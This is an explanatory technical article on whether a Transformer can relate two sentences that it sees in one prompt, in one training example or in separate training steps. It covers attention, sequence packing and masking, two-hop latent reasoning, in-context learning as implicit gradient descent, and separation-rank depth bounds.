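# Relating two sentences in a Transformer: seen at different training steps or placed together in the context window

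## Three ways a model can meet two sentences

A language model is a neural network that takes text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of it. Nearly all large models are Transformers, a design from 2017. A Transformer can directly compare the parts of a text while that text is in its input. Afterwards only the weights remain, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a text changes them only if someone trains the model on it.

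The difference is clearest when an answer depends on two texts. For example, the invented sentences "Ilse Brandt works for Norvik Glass" and "Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø" together answer the question "In which city is Ilse Brandt's employer based?", but neither does alone. Researchers call this a two-hop question, meaning that its answer needs two facts linked by a shared entity. The shared entity, here Norvik Glass, is called the bridge entity.

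A model can meet two sentences in three ways. With a shared prompt, both sentences are in the input when the user asks the question. With a shared training example, the model was trained on both sentences in one input, and neither is in the prompt when the user asks the question. With separate training examples, the model was trained on each sentence in a different input, perhaps weeks apart, and again neither is in the prompt.

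### What happens inside one input

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Beam, a large model from the company Reflection, has a list of 151,936 tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam turns each token into a vector, a row of 5,120 numbers, and passes the vectors through 52 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part.

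Attention is the part that compares positions. From the vector at each position i it computes three others: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It scores the query against the keys, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. Leaving out a scaling factor:

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ)

Both sums run only over position i and the positions before it, because the model has to predict the next token without seeing it. The feed-forward part then transforms the vector at each position separately. Allen-Zhu (2025) concludes in *Physics of Language Models* that a Transformer moves information between tokens only through attention. If attention cannot connect two positions, no information moves between them in that pass.

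When both sentences are in the prompt, a Transformer could reach the answer through attention in successive layers. In a lower layer, the position of "employer" in the question attends to the first sentence and picks up a vector for Norvik Glass. In a higher layer, a query built from that vector matches the key at "Tromsø", because the vector there has already taken in the company's name from earlier in its sentence. A given network may not have learned this route, and small ones often have not.

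These comparisons can only happen within the context window, the text that the model processes in one pass. Beam's first and longest training phase used windows of 16,384 tokens, and later phases extended them to about a million. In five out of six layers, Beam's attention reaches back only 512 tokens, so comparisons over longer distances depend on the remaining layers.

Later tokens never alter the keys and values of earlier ones, so the software computes them once and stores them in the key-value cache. With the dimensions in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the cache holds 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. When the Norvik Glass sentences share a prompt, they are held in this cache. Deleting the cache leaves the model exactly as it was before the prompt, with no information about Ilse Brandt.

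### What training adds

Training needs a measure of error. For a text of tokens w₁, w₂ and so on, the next-token loss is

L = −Σⱼ log p(wⱼ₊₁ | w₁ … wⱼ)

so each token costs more the less probable the model had made it. Suppose "Tromsø" is a single token and the model gives it a probability of one in ten thousand after "Norvik Glass is based in". That term of the loss is then about 9.2. At one in two it would be 0.7.

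A gradient step changes the weights so as to lower the loss. The software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∂L/∂θₜ

Here θ stands for the weights, t counts the steps, and η is the learning rate, a small number that scales each update. Beam's learning rate peaked at about 7.6 × 10⁻⁴ and fell to a thousandth of that by the end of training. Optimisers used in practice, including Beam's, also rescale each gradient using a running record of earlier ones, which changes the size of the update but not the principle. After a step on the Tromsø sentence, the model no longer has the sentence itself, but it should give "Tromsø" a somewhat higher probability in that spot.

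In practice, each training step uses many sentences. A training example is one input sequence, and a batch is the set of examples whose gradients the software averages into one update. Beam's first 3,547 steps used 178.53 billion tokens, or about 50 million tokens (3,072 sequences) per batch.

Two sentences in separate sequences of the same batch do not interact during that training step. The hardware processes the 3,072 sequences in parallel, but attention compares each query only with keys from its own sequence. The weights don't connect the sentences at that step either, because every gradient in the batch is computed from the same weights θₜ. The gradient for the Tromsø sentence is therefore the same whether or not the Ilse Brandt sentence is in the batch, and the two sentences' gradients are added together.

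Two sentences are slightly more connected in consecutive training steps than in the same batch, because the network processes the Tromsø sentence with weights that the Ilse Brandt sentence has already shifted. The shift is small, and its size depends on η. For most purposes, the two cases can be grouped together, since the sentences are separate training examples in both.

In a large shuffled corpus, two documents appear in separate examples by default. Beam's full run of 23.8 trillion tokens is about 1.45 billion sequences. If two short documents each appear once, at random, the chance that they land in the same sequence is about one in 1.45 billion. The chance that they share a batch is about one in 470,000, assuming a constant batch size. Related texts share an example because someone wrote them into one document or put them together when preparing the data.

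### What counts as "together"

A single training example can contain several documents. Because documents vary in length and training sequences do not, developers put several documents in one sequence, with a marker between them, a practice called packing. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), a paper on models of patient records, separates two decisions in packing: which texts go into a sequence, and whether attention may cross the boundaries between them.

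Suppose a packed sequence contains a staff page naming Ilse Brandt, a marker, and then a trade-register entry for Norvik Glass. *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training* (Zhao, Qu and colleagues, 2024) defines two masking regimes. Under plain causal masking, the model predicts each token from everything earlier in the sequence, so it can use the staff page to predict "Tromsø" in the register entry. Under intra-document causal masking, it predicts each token only from earlier tokens of the same document, so the staff page has no effect on that prediction.

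The mask itself is a small piece of arithmetic. Number the documents in the sequence and let φ(i) be the number of the document that contains position i. *Regret Pre-training* (2026) writes the rule as a term Mᵢⱼ that the software adds to each attention score:

Mᵢⱼ = −∞ if φ(i) ≠ φ(j), and otherwise 0

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so a position in another document gets an attention weight of exactly zero. For relating two sentences, packing with this mask is therefore the same as not packing. The code behind *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a Tamil model, actually unpacks each sequence for attention, cutting it at the end-of-text markers and passing the pieces to the attention routine as separate items.

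Developers differ on whether to let attention cross between texts packed into the same sequence. OpenAI's GPT-3 allowed it to save computation, according to *Efficient Sequence Packing without Cross-contamination* (2021). *KORMo* (2025) compares several masks for a Korean model and adopts the one that blocks attention between texts. Beam's developers block it too. The *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) describes deliberately allowing attention between packed documents in different languages so that the model can learn correspondences between them. Whether a model can attend from one text to another in the same sequence therefore depends on the mask.

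Even two sentences from the same document may not share a training example. In Beam's main training phase, the developers cut long documents into window-sized pieces and scattered the pieces across the run, so two sentences from distant chapters of one book could train the model at widely separate steps. Order matters as well, because attention only looks back. If the Tromsø sentence comes first, the network processes it without access to the later mention of Ilse Brandt. Two sentences share a training example if attention could run from the later one to the earlier one. Attention cannot cross a closed boundary between two documents, so those documents count as separate examples however close together they sit.

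### Three questions that sound alike

Asking whether a model can "connect" two sentences runs together at least three different things.

One question is whether the network can use the Ilse Brandt sentence while it is processing the Tromsø sentence. This is about reading, so it applies even if no one asks the model anything. *The Inductive Bias of In-Context Learning* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2021) formalised the question by comparing a network's output on both sentences in one input with its output on one sentence after a gradient step on the other. It proved that a simplified Transformer can model much stronger dependencies between the sentences when they share an input.

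Another question is whether a model trained on both sentences can answer the two-hop question immediately, with neither sentence in the context window. This requires latent reasoning, in which the model retrieves the employer, retrieves the employer's city, and joins the two inside the network without writing the intermediate step.

The remaining question is whether the model can answer if it first writes out the facts, as in "Ilse Brandt works for Norvik Glass. Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø. So the answer is Tromsø." These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. Whatever the model writes becomes part of its own input, so each fact needs only one retrieval from the weights, and attention can then join the facts as if both had been given in the prompt.

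Success on one of these questions is poor evidence about the others. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts of the same shape as the Norvik Glass pair, such as who is married to whom and where the spouse was born. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of texts. When the two facts came in separate documents, the models recalled each one and did well on the two-hop questions if they could reason step by step. They did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately. Whether the models appeared able to combine the facts therefore depended on whether the test allowed a chain of thought.

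Being able to attend to both sentences does not guarantee that a model can answer directly either. Allen-Zhu put three people's birth years in a prompt, added three statements of the form "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and had models complete a sentence giving Bob's year. The models had up to 8 billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens. With no unrelated text in the prompt, all of them were almost perfect at retrieving a year that it stated. On the two-hop task of giving Bob's year, nearly all scored within five percentage points of the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and only the largest Transformers reached about 50 per cent.

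Larger models do much better at this. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) with written reasoning switched off. When the prompt contained real-world facts with invented names, all three answered every two-hop question correctly. When they had to recall the facts from their weights, they answered 37 to 64 per cent correctly, counting only questions whose component facts the model had answered correctly one at a time. So current large models can easily join two facts in a short prompt, and most of the uncertainty is about joining facts they saw only in training.

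The term "latent reasoning" can mislead because papers use it differently. In *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*, Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) trained models on Wikipedia articles, singly or packed together, and then had them write out the relevant articles from memory before answering. They call this latent reasoning because the articles are absent from the prompt. Balesni and colleagues, like most others who use the term, would not call it latent, because the model writes out the articles before it answers. The packing experiments are evidence about answers given after written recall, and don't show whether the same models could have answered directly.

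The table sets the arrangements against the questions and gives the kind of evidence that bears on each combination.

| Arrangement | Is the first sentence usable while the network processes the second? | Can the model answer the two-hop question at once? | Can it answer after writing the facts out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prompt | Yes, through attention; this follows from the architecture | Both sentences are in view, which gives a baseline: tests with facts in the prompt (Allen-Zhu; Detkov and colleagues) | No test of memory, since the model can copy both facts |
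| Shared training example | Yes, during training, if the mask and the order allow it | Fine-tuning on invented facts placed in one document (Balesni and colleagues) | Further training on packed articles, followed by written recall (Prato and colleagues) |
| Separate training examples | Only through the change in the weights: theory (Levine and colleagues) and experiments that update weights during reading | Fine-tuning on invented facts in separate documents (Balesni and colleagues); small models trained from scratch | The same fine-tuned models with a chain of thought (Balesni and colleagues); training on unpacked articles (Prato and colleagues) |

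The small models in the bottom row come from work such as *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer Transformer on symbolic facts and so knew everything it had processed. Detkov and colleagues instead ask a released model about real directors and their birth years. Their result can't be assigned to a row of the table with certainty, because the pretraining text may have contained a page that named both the film and the year. They discarded questions where Wikidata, the public database behind their facts, linked the two ends directly. That removes some of the doubt, but a database link is only a rough guide to which facts have appeared on the same page. Invented facts remove the doubt entirely, but the model has to learn them through a short burst of fine-tuning, which may not store a fact in the way that months of training on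 varied text do.

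## What a gradient step stores and what attention can read

A single linear layer is enough to show what a network stores when it trains on one sentence. The layer multiplies an input vector x by a weight matrix W to give the output y = Wx. Linear layers compute the queries, keys and values in attention and do most of the computation in the feed-forward part. The network's last linear layer gives each possible next token a score. A softmax, the exponential formula that also produces attention weights, turns these scores into probabilities.

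### The weight change from one sentence

Suppose the vector x₁ enters the layer while the network processes a sentence in training. Let δ₁ be the error signal, meaning the rate at which the loss would change with each entry of the layer's output. Output entry i is the sum over j of Wᵢⱼ times input entry j, so the loss changes with the weight Wᵢⱼ at a rate of error entry i times input entry j. A gradient step therefore changes the whole matrix by

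ΔW = −η δ₁x₁ᵀ

where δ₁x₁ᵀ, the outer product, is the grid of all products of an entry of δ₁ with an entry of x₁. When a later sentence sends a vector x₂ through the layer, the change adds this to the output:

ΔW x₂ = −η δ₁ (x₁·x₂)

So through this layer, the later sentence receives only the earlier sentence's error signal, multiplied by the learning rate and the dot product of the two inputs.

The final layer's error signal is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. Suppose the only possible tokens are "Tromsø" and "Oslo", and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 after "Norvik Glass is based in". Then δ₁ = (0.2 − 1, 0.8 − 0) = (−0.8, 0.8). Let x₁ = (1, 2, 2) and η = 10⁻⁴, the top of the range Levine and colleagues give as common. The step adds 10⁻⁴ × (0.8, 1.6, 1.6) to the row of weights for Tromsø and subtracts the same from the row for Oslo. If the same words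 appear again, the dot product is 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Tromsø's score rises by 0.00072, Oslo's falls by the same amount, and the probability of Tromsø moves from 0.2 to about 0.2002.

The effects of repetition accumulate, but each repetition adds less than the last because the error signal shrinks as the prediction improves. In this toy layer, Tromsø reaches a probability of one half after about 1,190 repetitions.

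Real layers are much wider, and their width matters as much as η. If a vector has 5,120 entries of size about one, as Beam's might, its dot product with itself is about 5,120 instead of 9. One step on this sentence alone would then raise Tromsø's score by 0.4. But in a pretraining batch the size of Beam's, this one prediction contributes about a 50-millionth of the averaged gradient. Optimisers that rescale gradients enlarge the whole update without giving any one sentence a larger share. Fine-tuning on a few sentences at a time can therefore leave a much stronger trace of each sentence than pretraining at the same learning rate.

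### The same item in the context window

When the sentence is in the prompt, attention holds a key and a value for each of its tokens. If the key is x₁ and the value is −δ₁ = (0.8, −0.8), attention stores exactly what the gradient step stored. Linear attention, a simplified form without the softmax, multiplies each value by the dot product of its key with the query. For the query (2, 1, 0), the dot product is 4 and the output is (3.2, −3.2). For the same input, the gradient step contributes (0.00032, −0.00032). The attention output is larger by a factor of 1/η, or 10,000.

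The learning rate affected the matrices that produce queries and keys throughout training, but it does not multiply an item when attention reads it.

The table also shows the weight that ordinary softmax attention would give the item if the window held 1,000 other tokens, each with a score of zero against the query.

| Later vector | Dot product with x₁ | Change in Tromsø's score after one gradient step | Linear attention output for Tromsø | Softmax attention weight |
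|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 2) | 9 | +0.00072 | 7.2 | 89% |
| (2, 1, 0) | 4 | +0.00032 | 3.2 | 5% |
| (2, −1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1% |
| (0, −1, 0) | −2 | −0.00016 | −1.6 | 0.01% |

Both routes depend on how well the new vector matches the old one. Softmax attention is far more selective because the weight grows exponentially with the match, and a good match can retrieve the stored value almost completely. After a gradient step, even a perfect match retrieves only a small fraction of the stored value, and a vector pointing the opposite way changes the output in the opposite direction.

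The stored content also differs in practice. An error signal contains only what would have lowered the loss on the first sentence. If the model had already given Tromsø a probability of 0.99, the error would have been 0.01 and the step would have stored almost nothing. Attention computes its values from the vectors at each position and doesn't use an error signal. Training on "Ilse Brandt works for Norvik Glass" makes the company's name more likely after "Ilse Brandt works for". If the sentence is in the prompt instead, the vectors for all of it stay available to any later token whose query matches them.

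### Training as a sum of stored pairs

Over many gradient steps the changes add up. If a layer starts with weights W₀ and trains on inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, its output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x − Σₜ ηₜ δₜ (xₜ·x)

The sum has the form of linear attention, with every past input as a key and every past error signal as a value. This rewriting is exact for plain gradient descent, and its mathematics goes back to 1964. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) study it in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*.

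In this form, training never removes terms from the sum. Later training damages earlier learning by adding terms that match the same inputs. Irie and colleagues trained a small network on pictures of handwritten digits until it reached 97 per cent accuracy, and then on pictures of clothing that used the same ten output labels. Accuracy on digits fell to 45 per cent. The network labelled one clear "1" as a "3" because the digit matched stored pictures of dresses, which had label 3. Every term from the digits was still in the sum, and leaving out the clothing terms would have restored the old performance, but a linear layer cannot leave them out because it stores only the total.

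The same paper also looked for matches in text. It trained a small recurrent network, an older design that reads through a running state, on Wikipedia articles, then fed it a passage about a warship and looked for the training inputs with the largest dot products. The top three were sentences of similar structure from articles about other warships. A similarly structured sentence about the singer Nina Simone was not among them. These are a few chosen examples from a small model, but they suggest that a match depends on subject as well as wording.

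This is a difficulty for the Norvik Glass pair because the question "In which city is Ilse Brandt's employer based?" does not contain the company's name. Earlier layers must retrieve "Norvik Glass" and add it to the question's vectors before those vectors can match the Tromsø sentence's vectors well.

For a whole network the dot product of inputs gives way to a dot product of gradients. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, show that one gradient step on a text D changes the log-probability of another text Q by

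η (g_Q · g_D) + a remainder of order η²

where each g is the gradient of that text's log-probability with respect to all the weights. A positive product means that training on D helps with Q, and a negative one means interference. Dividing g_Q·g_D by g_D·g_D gives a transfer ratio. In the limit of very small steps, each bit that training saves on D saves that many bits on Q. Training that does not make D itself more predictable therefore does nothing for Q. Chlon and Huang's example of a ratio of zero is a fact and its reversal, such as "Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø" and a sentence that starts from Tromsø and asks for the company.

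### Whether reading a prompt amounts to training on it

If a trained layer can be written as attention, then a model might be doing a kind of training when it attends to its prompt. Researchers used this idea to try to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay fixed.

The clearest case is a construction by von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. The prompt contains N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and a further input x whose y is missing. A linear model with weights W₀ could learn from the pairs by one gradient step on the mean squared error, which would change its weights by

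ΔW = (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₀xᵢ) xᵢᵀ

Now take one linear attention layer. Choose query and key matrices that copy the x part of each token, a value matrix that computes W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, and a final matrix that multiplies by η/N. The layer's output for the new input is

(η/N) Σᵢ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·x) = −ΔW x

This is what the gradient step would have added to the prediction, except for the sign, which a later matrix can flip. For example, suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new input is 3, the starting weight is 0 and η = 0.4. The gradient step sets the weight to 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2, which gives a prediction of 6. The attention layer also computes 6, without changing any weights.

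The η in this construction is a number inside one of the layer's matrices, so training can set it to whatever value works best, such as 0.4. It need not be close to the 10⁻⁴ that scales the network's own updates. The linear model that "learns" is a small one implied by the layer's weights, not the network itself.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained linear attention layers on random regression problems and found that training produced the constructed weights, up to a rescaling. Chlon and Huang show that, on noisy linear regression problems, one gradient step of the best size has exactly the same expected error as one linear attention layer with a learned step size, whatever the number of examples. Both are less accurate than an ideal predictor given the same prompt. In the cases they worked out, a single step needed 1.2 to 3.8 times as many examples to match the ideal predictor, while five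 or more steps needed at most 6 per cent more.

Without linear attention, the match is less exact. Von Oswald and colleagues could not get a single softmax layer to match a gradient step, although two attention heads can come close if one subtracts from the other. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) shows that attention over scored attempts in a prompt can imitate a reinforcement-learning update, but the match is again exact only under simplifying conditions.

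In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) made the larger claim that ordinary language models implicitly fine-tune themselves as they read. They dropped the softmax from the attention formula and split the result into a part from the question and a part from the examples. The examples' part has the form ΔW q, where ΔW is a sum of outer products of values and keys, and q is the query. This algebra is correct for linear attention, but it does not show that the values are gradients of any loss. Dai and colleagues treated them as gradients by analogy.

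Their experiments used GPT models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on six classification tasks. They compared a prompt of up to 32 examples with one pass of fine-tuning on the same examples in the same order. Of the questions that each model got wrong with no examples but right after fine-tuning, the smaller model also got 86 per cent right with the prompt, and the larger model 89 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompt worked much better overall. On one sentiment task the smaller model scored 70.5 per cent with no examples, 73.9 after fine-tuning and 92.7 with the prompt, which is high enough to get most of almost any subset of the questions right.

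Dai and colleagues also found that the prompt and fine-tuning moved the attention outputs in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.19 for the smaller model, compared with about zero for random changes. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, traced part of this similarity to the measure, which normalised the vectors before subtracting them. Two unrelated random changes can score 0.25 when measured this way. Without the normalisation, a network with random, untrained weights scored at least as high as the trained one on four of five tasks, although it cannot learn from a prompt. On a second measure, which compares changes in attention scores, the trained network scored higher on three of the five tasks.

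Deutch and colleagues also note that a prompt's effect on a layer's attention output depends only on the layers below, while the gradient for that layer also depends on the layers above, because the error signal travels down from the output. When they tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer using only what is available at that layer, the average similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.10 to 0.17, which is still low.

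*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) raises further objections. Von Oswald's networks trained only on regression problems, whereas language models train on text. At the size of LLaMA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, the constructed query and key matrices would be more than 99.99 per cent zeros, and the model's real matrices are far less sparse. A gradient averaged over a set of examples is also the same in any order, but a model's answer depends heavily on the order of examples in its prompt. This rules out an exact match with batch gradient descent. It does not by itself rule out the example-by-example version that Dai and colleagues used, but Shen and colleagues found that the model's answers were more sensitive to the order of examples in the prompt than that version was.

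They then compared fine-tuning with prompting on LLaMA-7B, using up to eight examples. The ten most likely next tokens after fine-tuning overlapped less with those from prompting than the tokens from two differently ordered prompts overlapped with each other. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies between 36 and 49 per cent on four tasks, and it took 512 examples to reach 65 to 75 per cent, about what prompting achieved with a handful. The low accuracy is partly due to the training recipe, which made 200 passes over very few examples and so made overfitting likely. A different recipe might have come closer to matching the prompt. Even so, no one has shown that a language model trained on ordinary text processes its prompt by doing gradient descent on its own weights, and the similarity scores that seemed to show this are not good evidence for it.

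### Exact equivalences from 2025 and 2026

Newer work avoids the linear approximation. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a Transformer block as a certain change to the block's feed-forward weights. For one block without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, the argument takes two lines. Let a be the attention output at some token without the prompt, a + d the output with it, and W the first feed-forward matrix. Choose

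ΔW = W d aᵀ / (a·a)

Then ΔW a = W d, so (W + ΔW)a = W(a + d). The block with changed weights and no prompt gives the same output as the original block with the prompt.

This result holds with softmax attention, and later papers extend it. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) covers every position, later blocks and layer normalisation. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) covers designs such as Gemma, Llama and Mistral.

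But an exact equivalence of this kind holds for any prompt and any weights, even random ones, so it isn't evidence that a model has learned anything. Dherin and colleagues also write the weight changes as a series of gradient steps, one for each prompt token, and they acknowledge that any series of additions to a matrix can be written this way. They think the interesting part is that each step measures how much one more token changes the attention output.

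This change and the weight update from training are both outer products, but they are built around different vectors. Training stores its error signal against the old input x₁, so a later input has to resemble x₁ to retrieve it. Dherin's change is built around a, the vector of the token about to use it, so the match is always exact, and dividing by a·a cancels the scale. Every token therefore needs a different change, and the model never actually computes these changes. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) approximates them with a single lasting change by fitting an average over many example tokens.

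Chlon and Huang reach a similar conclusion from the attention formula. They write a softmax head's unnormalised output over the prompt as a sum of outer products of values and keys, each with its own step size, (eᵐ − 1)/m, where m is the match between query and key. For the vectors in the table above, the step size is 900 when the match is 9, 13.4 when it is 4, and 1 when it is 0. A prompt therefore acts like a weight update that attention recalculates for each token, with large steps where the stored text is relevant. A gradient step has to use the same η for every later question.

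That may also explain why updating the weights during reading helps some networks more than others. In *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language*, Melis (2022) argues informally that attention is already a memory made of outer products, which leaves less for gradient steps to capture.

### Counting both routes in bits

Chlon and Huang also compare the two routes by their results, with no assumption that they work alike. With the loss counted in bits (−log₂ p), the gain from a text is the number of bits it saves on an answer, whether the text is in the prompt or the model has trained on it. For both routes,

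expected gain = bits stored + prior repair − decoding loss

The memory is either the key-value cache or the changed weights. The bits stored are the information about the answer that a perfect reader could get from this memory. Prior repair is the improvement in prediction that comes from better general expectations, such as expecting the answer to be the name of a city. A text can provide this improvement even if it contains no information about the particular answer. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the perfect reader's.

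Suppose Norvik Glass is equally likely to be in any of eight cities, and the model at first assigns each a probability of 1/16, with the rest spread over words that are never correct. Its loss on the correct city is 4 bits. With the sentence in the prompt, the model assigns the correct city a probability of 1/2, which reduces the loss to 1 bit. The 3-bit gain equals 3 bits stored, plus 1 bit of prior repair, minus 1 bit of decoding loss.

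Suppose that after fine-tuning the model assigns probability 1/8 to each of the eight cities. The correct answer then has a surprisal of 3 bits, a gain of 1 bit. The weights may store nothing about the sentence, and the model may have learned only to expect one of these cities (0 + 1 − 0). Or the weights may contain all 3 bits, in changes too small for the network to use (3 + 1 − 3). The score is the same in both cases, so a model's failure to answer after fine-tuning does not show that the weights lack the information.

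If the text fits in the context window, the cache keeps all of it, and no memory can store more about the answer than the text contains. Chlon and Huang deduce that fine-tuning can then outperform prompting by at most the prompt's decoding loss. If fine-tuning does better, the model failed to use some of the information in its prompt. Fine-tuned weights may also store everything about a short text if the update is precise enough, and in that case fine-tuning and prompting differ only in decoding.

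When a text is longer than the context window, the cache loses whatever no longer fits. The weights can still store more, up to a limit set by the number of trainable weights and the bits in each. In a small Transformer that Chlon and Huang trained on regression problems, fine-tuning did better than a cache limited to 8 examples once there were 128 or more examples to learn from. When the cache could hold 16 examples, fine-tuning did better once there were 256 or more.

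The decomposition applies to every model because it follows from splitting one logarithm into three parts. The values of its terms depend on how well a given model decodes each kind of memory, so it does not predict whether the prompt or fine-tuning will work better in that model. When the texts fit in the window, the better method differed between experiments. In the small Transformer, the prompt was better by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, and every fine-tuning schedule tested made the results worse. In GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fine-tuning on four passages of Shakespeare predicted further passages better than putting the four in the prompt, by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token. Chlon and Huang attribute that advantage to prior repair that GPT-2 did not get from its prompt. Fine-tuning had made the model better at predicting Shakespeare in general, which is different from connecting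 a person's employer to a city.

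## A theorem on how strongly the two sentences can interact

A single linear layer shows what one gradient step stores, but a Transformer has dozens of layers, and each can combine what the others stored. Levine and colleagues tried to measure how strongly a whole network can relate two sentences when they share an input and when they don't. Their bounds suggest that separating the sentences weakens this relation about as much as removing four to six layers would. However, with the constants written out, the bounds don't prove that separation weakens it at all.

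### Two functions of the same two sentences

Let S₁ be "Ilse Brandt works for Norvik Glass" and S₂ be "Norvik Glass is based in Tromsø". The in-context representation is the vector that the network computes at some position when it reads both sentences as one input:

y(S₁, S₂; θₜ)

For the sequential representation, a gradient step on S₁ changes the weights from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, and the network then reads S₂ alone:

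y(S₂; θₜ₊₁)

Both functions depend on both sentences. In the second, S₁ appears only inside the weights, and η multiplies everything it contributes.

The theorem concerns a simplified Transformer with linear attention, which has no softmax. The network also leaves out vector normalisation and the ReLU, the function in the feed-forward part that sets negative numbers to zero.

### Separation rank

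Levine and colleagues compare the two functions by their separation rank. For a function whose inputs are split into two groups, A and B, the separation rank is the smallest number of terms that add up to the function, where each term is a function of A multiplied by a function of B.

Suppose each sentence names one of two companies, Norvik Glass or Halden Paper. The table gives two functions of the pair.

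| Company in S₁ | Company in S₂ | Function of rank 1 | Function of rank 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norvik Glass | Norvik Glass | 6 | 1 |
| Norvik Glass | Halden Paper | 3 | 0 |
| Halden Paper | Norvik Glass | 4 | 0 |
| Halden Paper | Halden Paper | 2 | 1 |

The rank-1 function is a single product of two factors, one that depends on S₁ (3 or 2) and one that depends on S₂ (2 or 1). Whatever S₁ is, "Norvik Glass" in S₂ gives twice the value of "Halden Paper". The rank-2 function tests whether the two sentences name the same company. No single product can do this, because a zero in the second row would require one of the factors to be zero, which would also put a zero in the first or last row. Two products are enough, one for each company. With a thousand companies, the same test has a separation rank of 1,000. Joining the Norvik Glass sentences requires this kind of match.

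Exact rank ignores how large the pieces are. If the last entry in the table were 0.0001 instead of 1, the rank would still be 2, although a rank-1 function would be almost identical. Levine and colleagues therefore use an ε-separation rank, the lowest rank of any function that stays within ε of the original everywhere. In the sequential case, a term multiplied by a small learning rate may be too small to raise this rank.

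They also had to decide which inputs belong to which sentence. Training adjusts the word vectors too, which complicates the obvious choice of putting those of S₁ in one group and those of S₂ in the other. The network in the theorem uses the same vectors to represent input words and to score possible next tokens. A training step on S₁ therefore changes the vector for "Tromsø", which is not in S₁, because "Tromsø" was one of the wrong next tokens.

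The solution is to mark every use of a word vector. If S₁ calls for the vector, they multiply it entry by entry by a marker vector a, and if S₂ calls for it, by a marker vector b. After the gradient step, a word in S₂ enters the network as

(m − η g(a)) ⊙ b

where m is the word's old vector, g(a) is the gradient for that vector, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. The rank now counts products of a function of a and a function of b. Setting both markers to all ones gives back the original network.

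### The bounds and the depth deficit

Let L be the number of layers and d the width, meaning the number of entries in each vector. For networks with more than log₃ d layers, the upper bounds are

in-context: log(rank) = Õ(L · d)

sequential: log(ε-rank) = Õ((L + ½ log₃ η) · d)

The symbol Õ means "of at most this order", ignoring constant factors and logarithms of the width, the depth and the number of attention heads. Since η is below one, its logarithm is negative, so the sequential bound is lower.

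The in-context bound comes from *The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (Levine, Wies and colleagues, 2020), which found that the log of the rank at first triples with each added layer. After about log₃ d layers, the width d limits this growth, and each further layer adds only an amount proportional to d. Beam has a width of 5,120, so growth slows after about 7.8 layers, and most of its 52 layers are in the slower regime.

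In that regime, the sequential bound has the form of an in-context bound for a network with ½ log₃(1/η) fewer layers. The difference is 4.2 layers at a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁴ and 6.3 at 10⁻⁶, and each tenfold cut in the learning rate adds about one more. The paper's figure of "~6" therefore corresponds to the low end of the learning rates it considers. For Beam, the formula gives 3.3 layers at the peak learning rate and 6.4 at the end of training.

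A deficit of four layers could be a real handicap for one network and make little difference to another, depending on their depth and width. Levine and colleagues (2020) trained ordinary Transformers, with softmax and ReLU, at depths from 6 to 48 layers. Among small networks with equal numbers of parameters, the deeper ones did no better and sometimes did worse. They fitted a curve to these results and projected that the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 model, which has 24 layers, should have had 32, while the 175-billion-parameter version would have done better with 80 layers than with its 96.

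### How the learning rate enters the proof

Each layer multiplies a query, a key and a value, each of which is linear in the layer's input, so its output is a polynomial of degree 3. The second layer multiplies three such polynomials, which gives degree 9, and L layers give degree 3ᴸ. For 24 layers, the degree is about 282 billion.

Expanding the polynomial gives a sum of terms, each a product of some entries of a and some entries of b. Each term therefore has rank 1, so the rank of the whole polynomial is at most the number of different terms. If every vector were a single number, one layer could produce only a³, a²b, ab² and b³, so the rank would be at most 4. Two layers could produce ten terms. With d numbers in each vector, the number of terms is at most roughly (3ᴸ/d)²ᵈ, and its logarithm grows in proportion to L·d.

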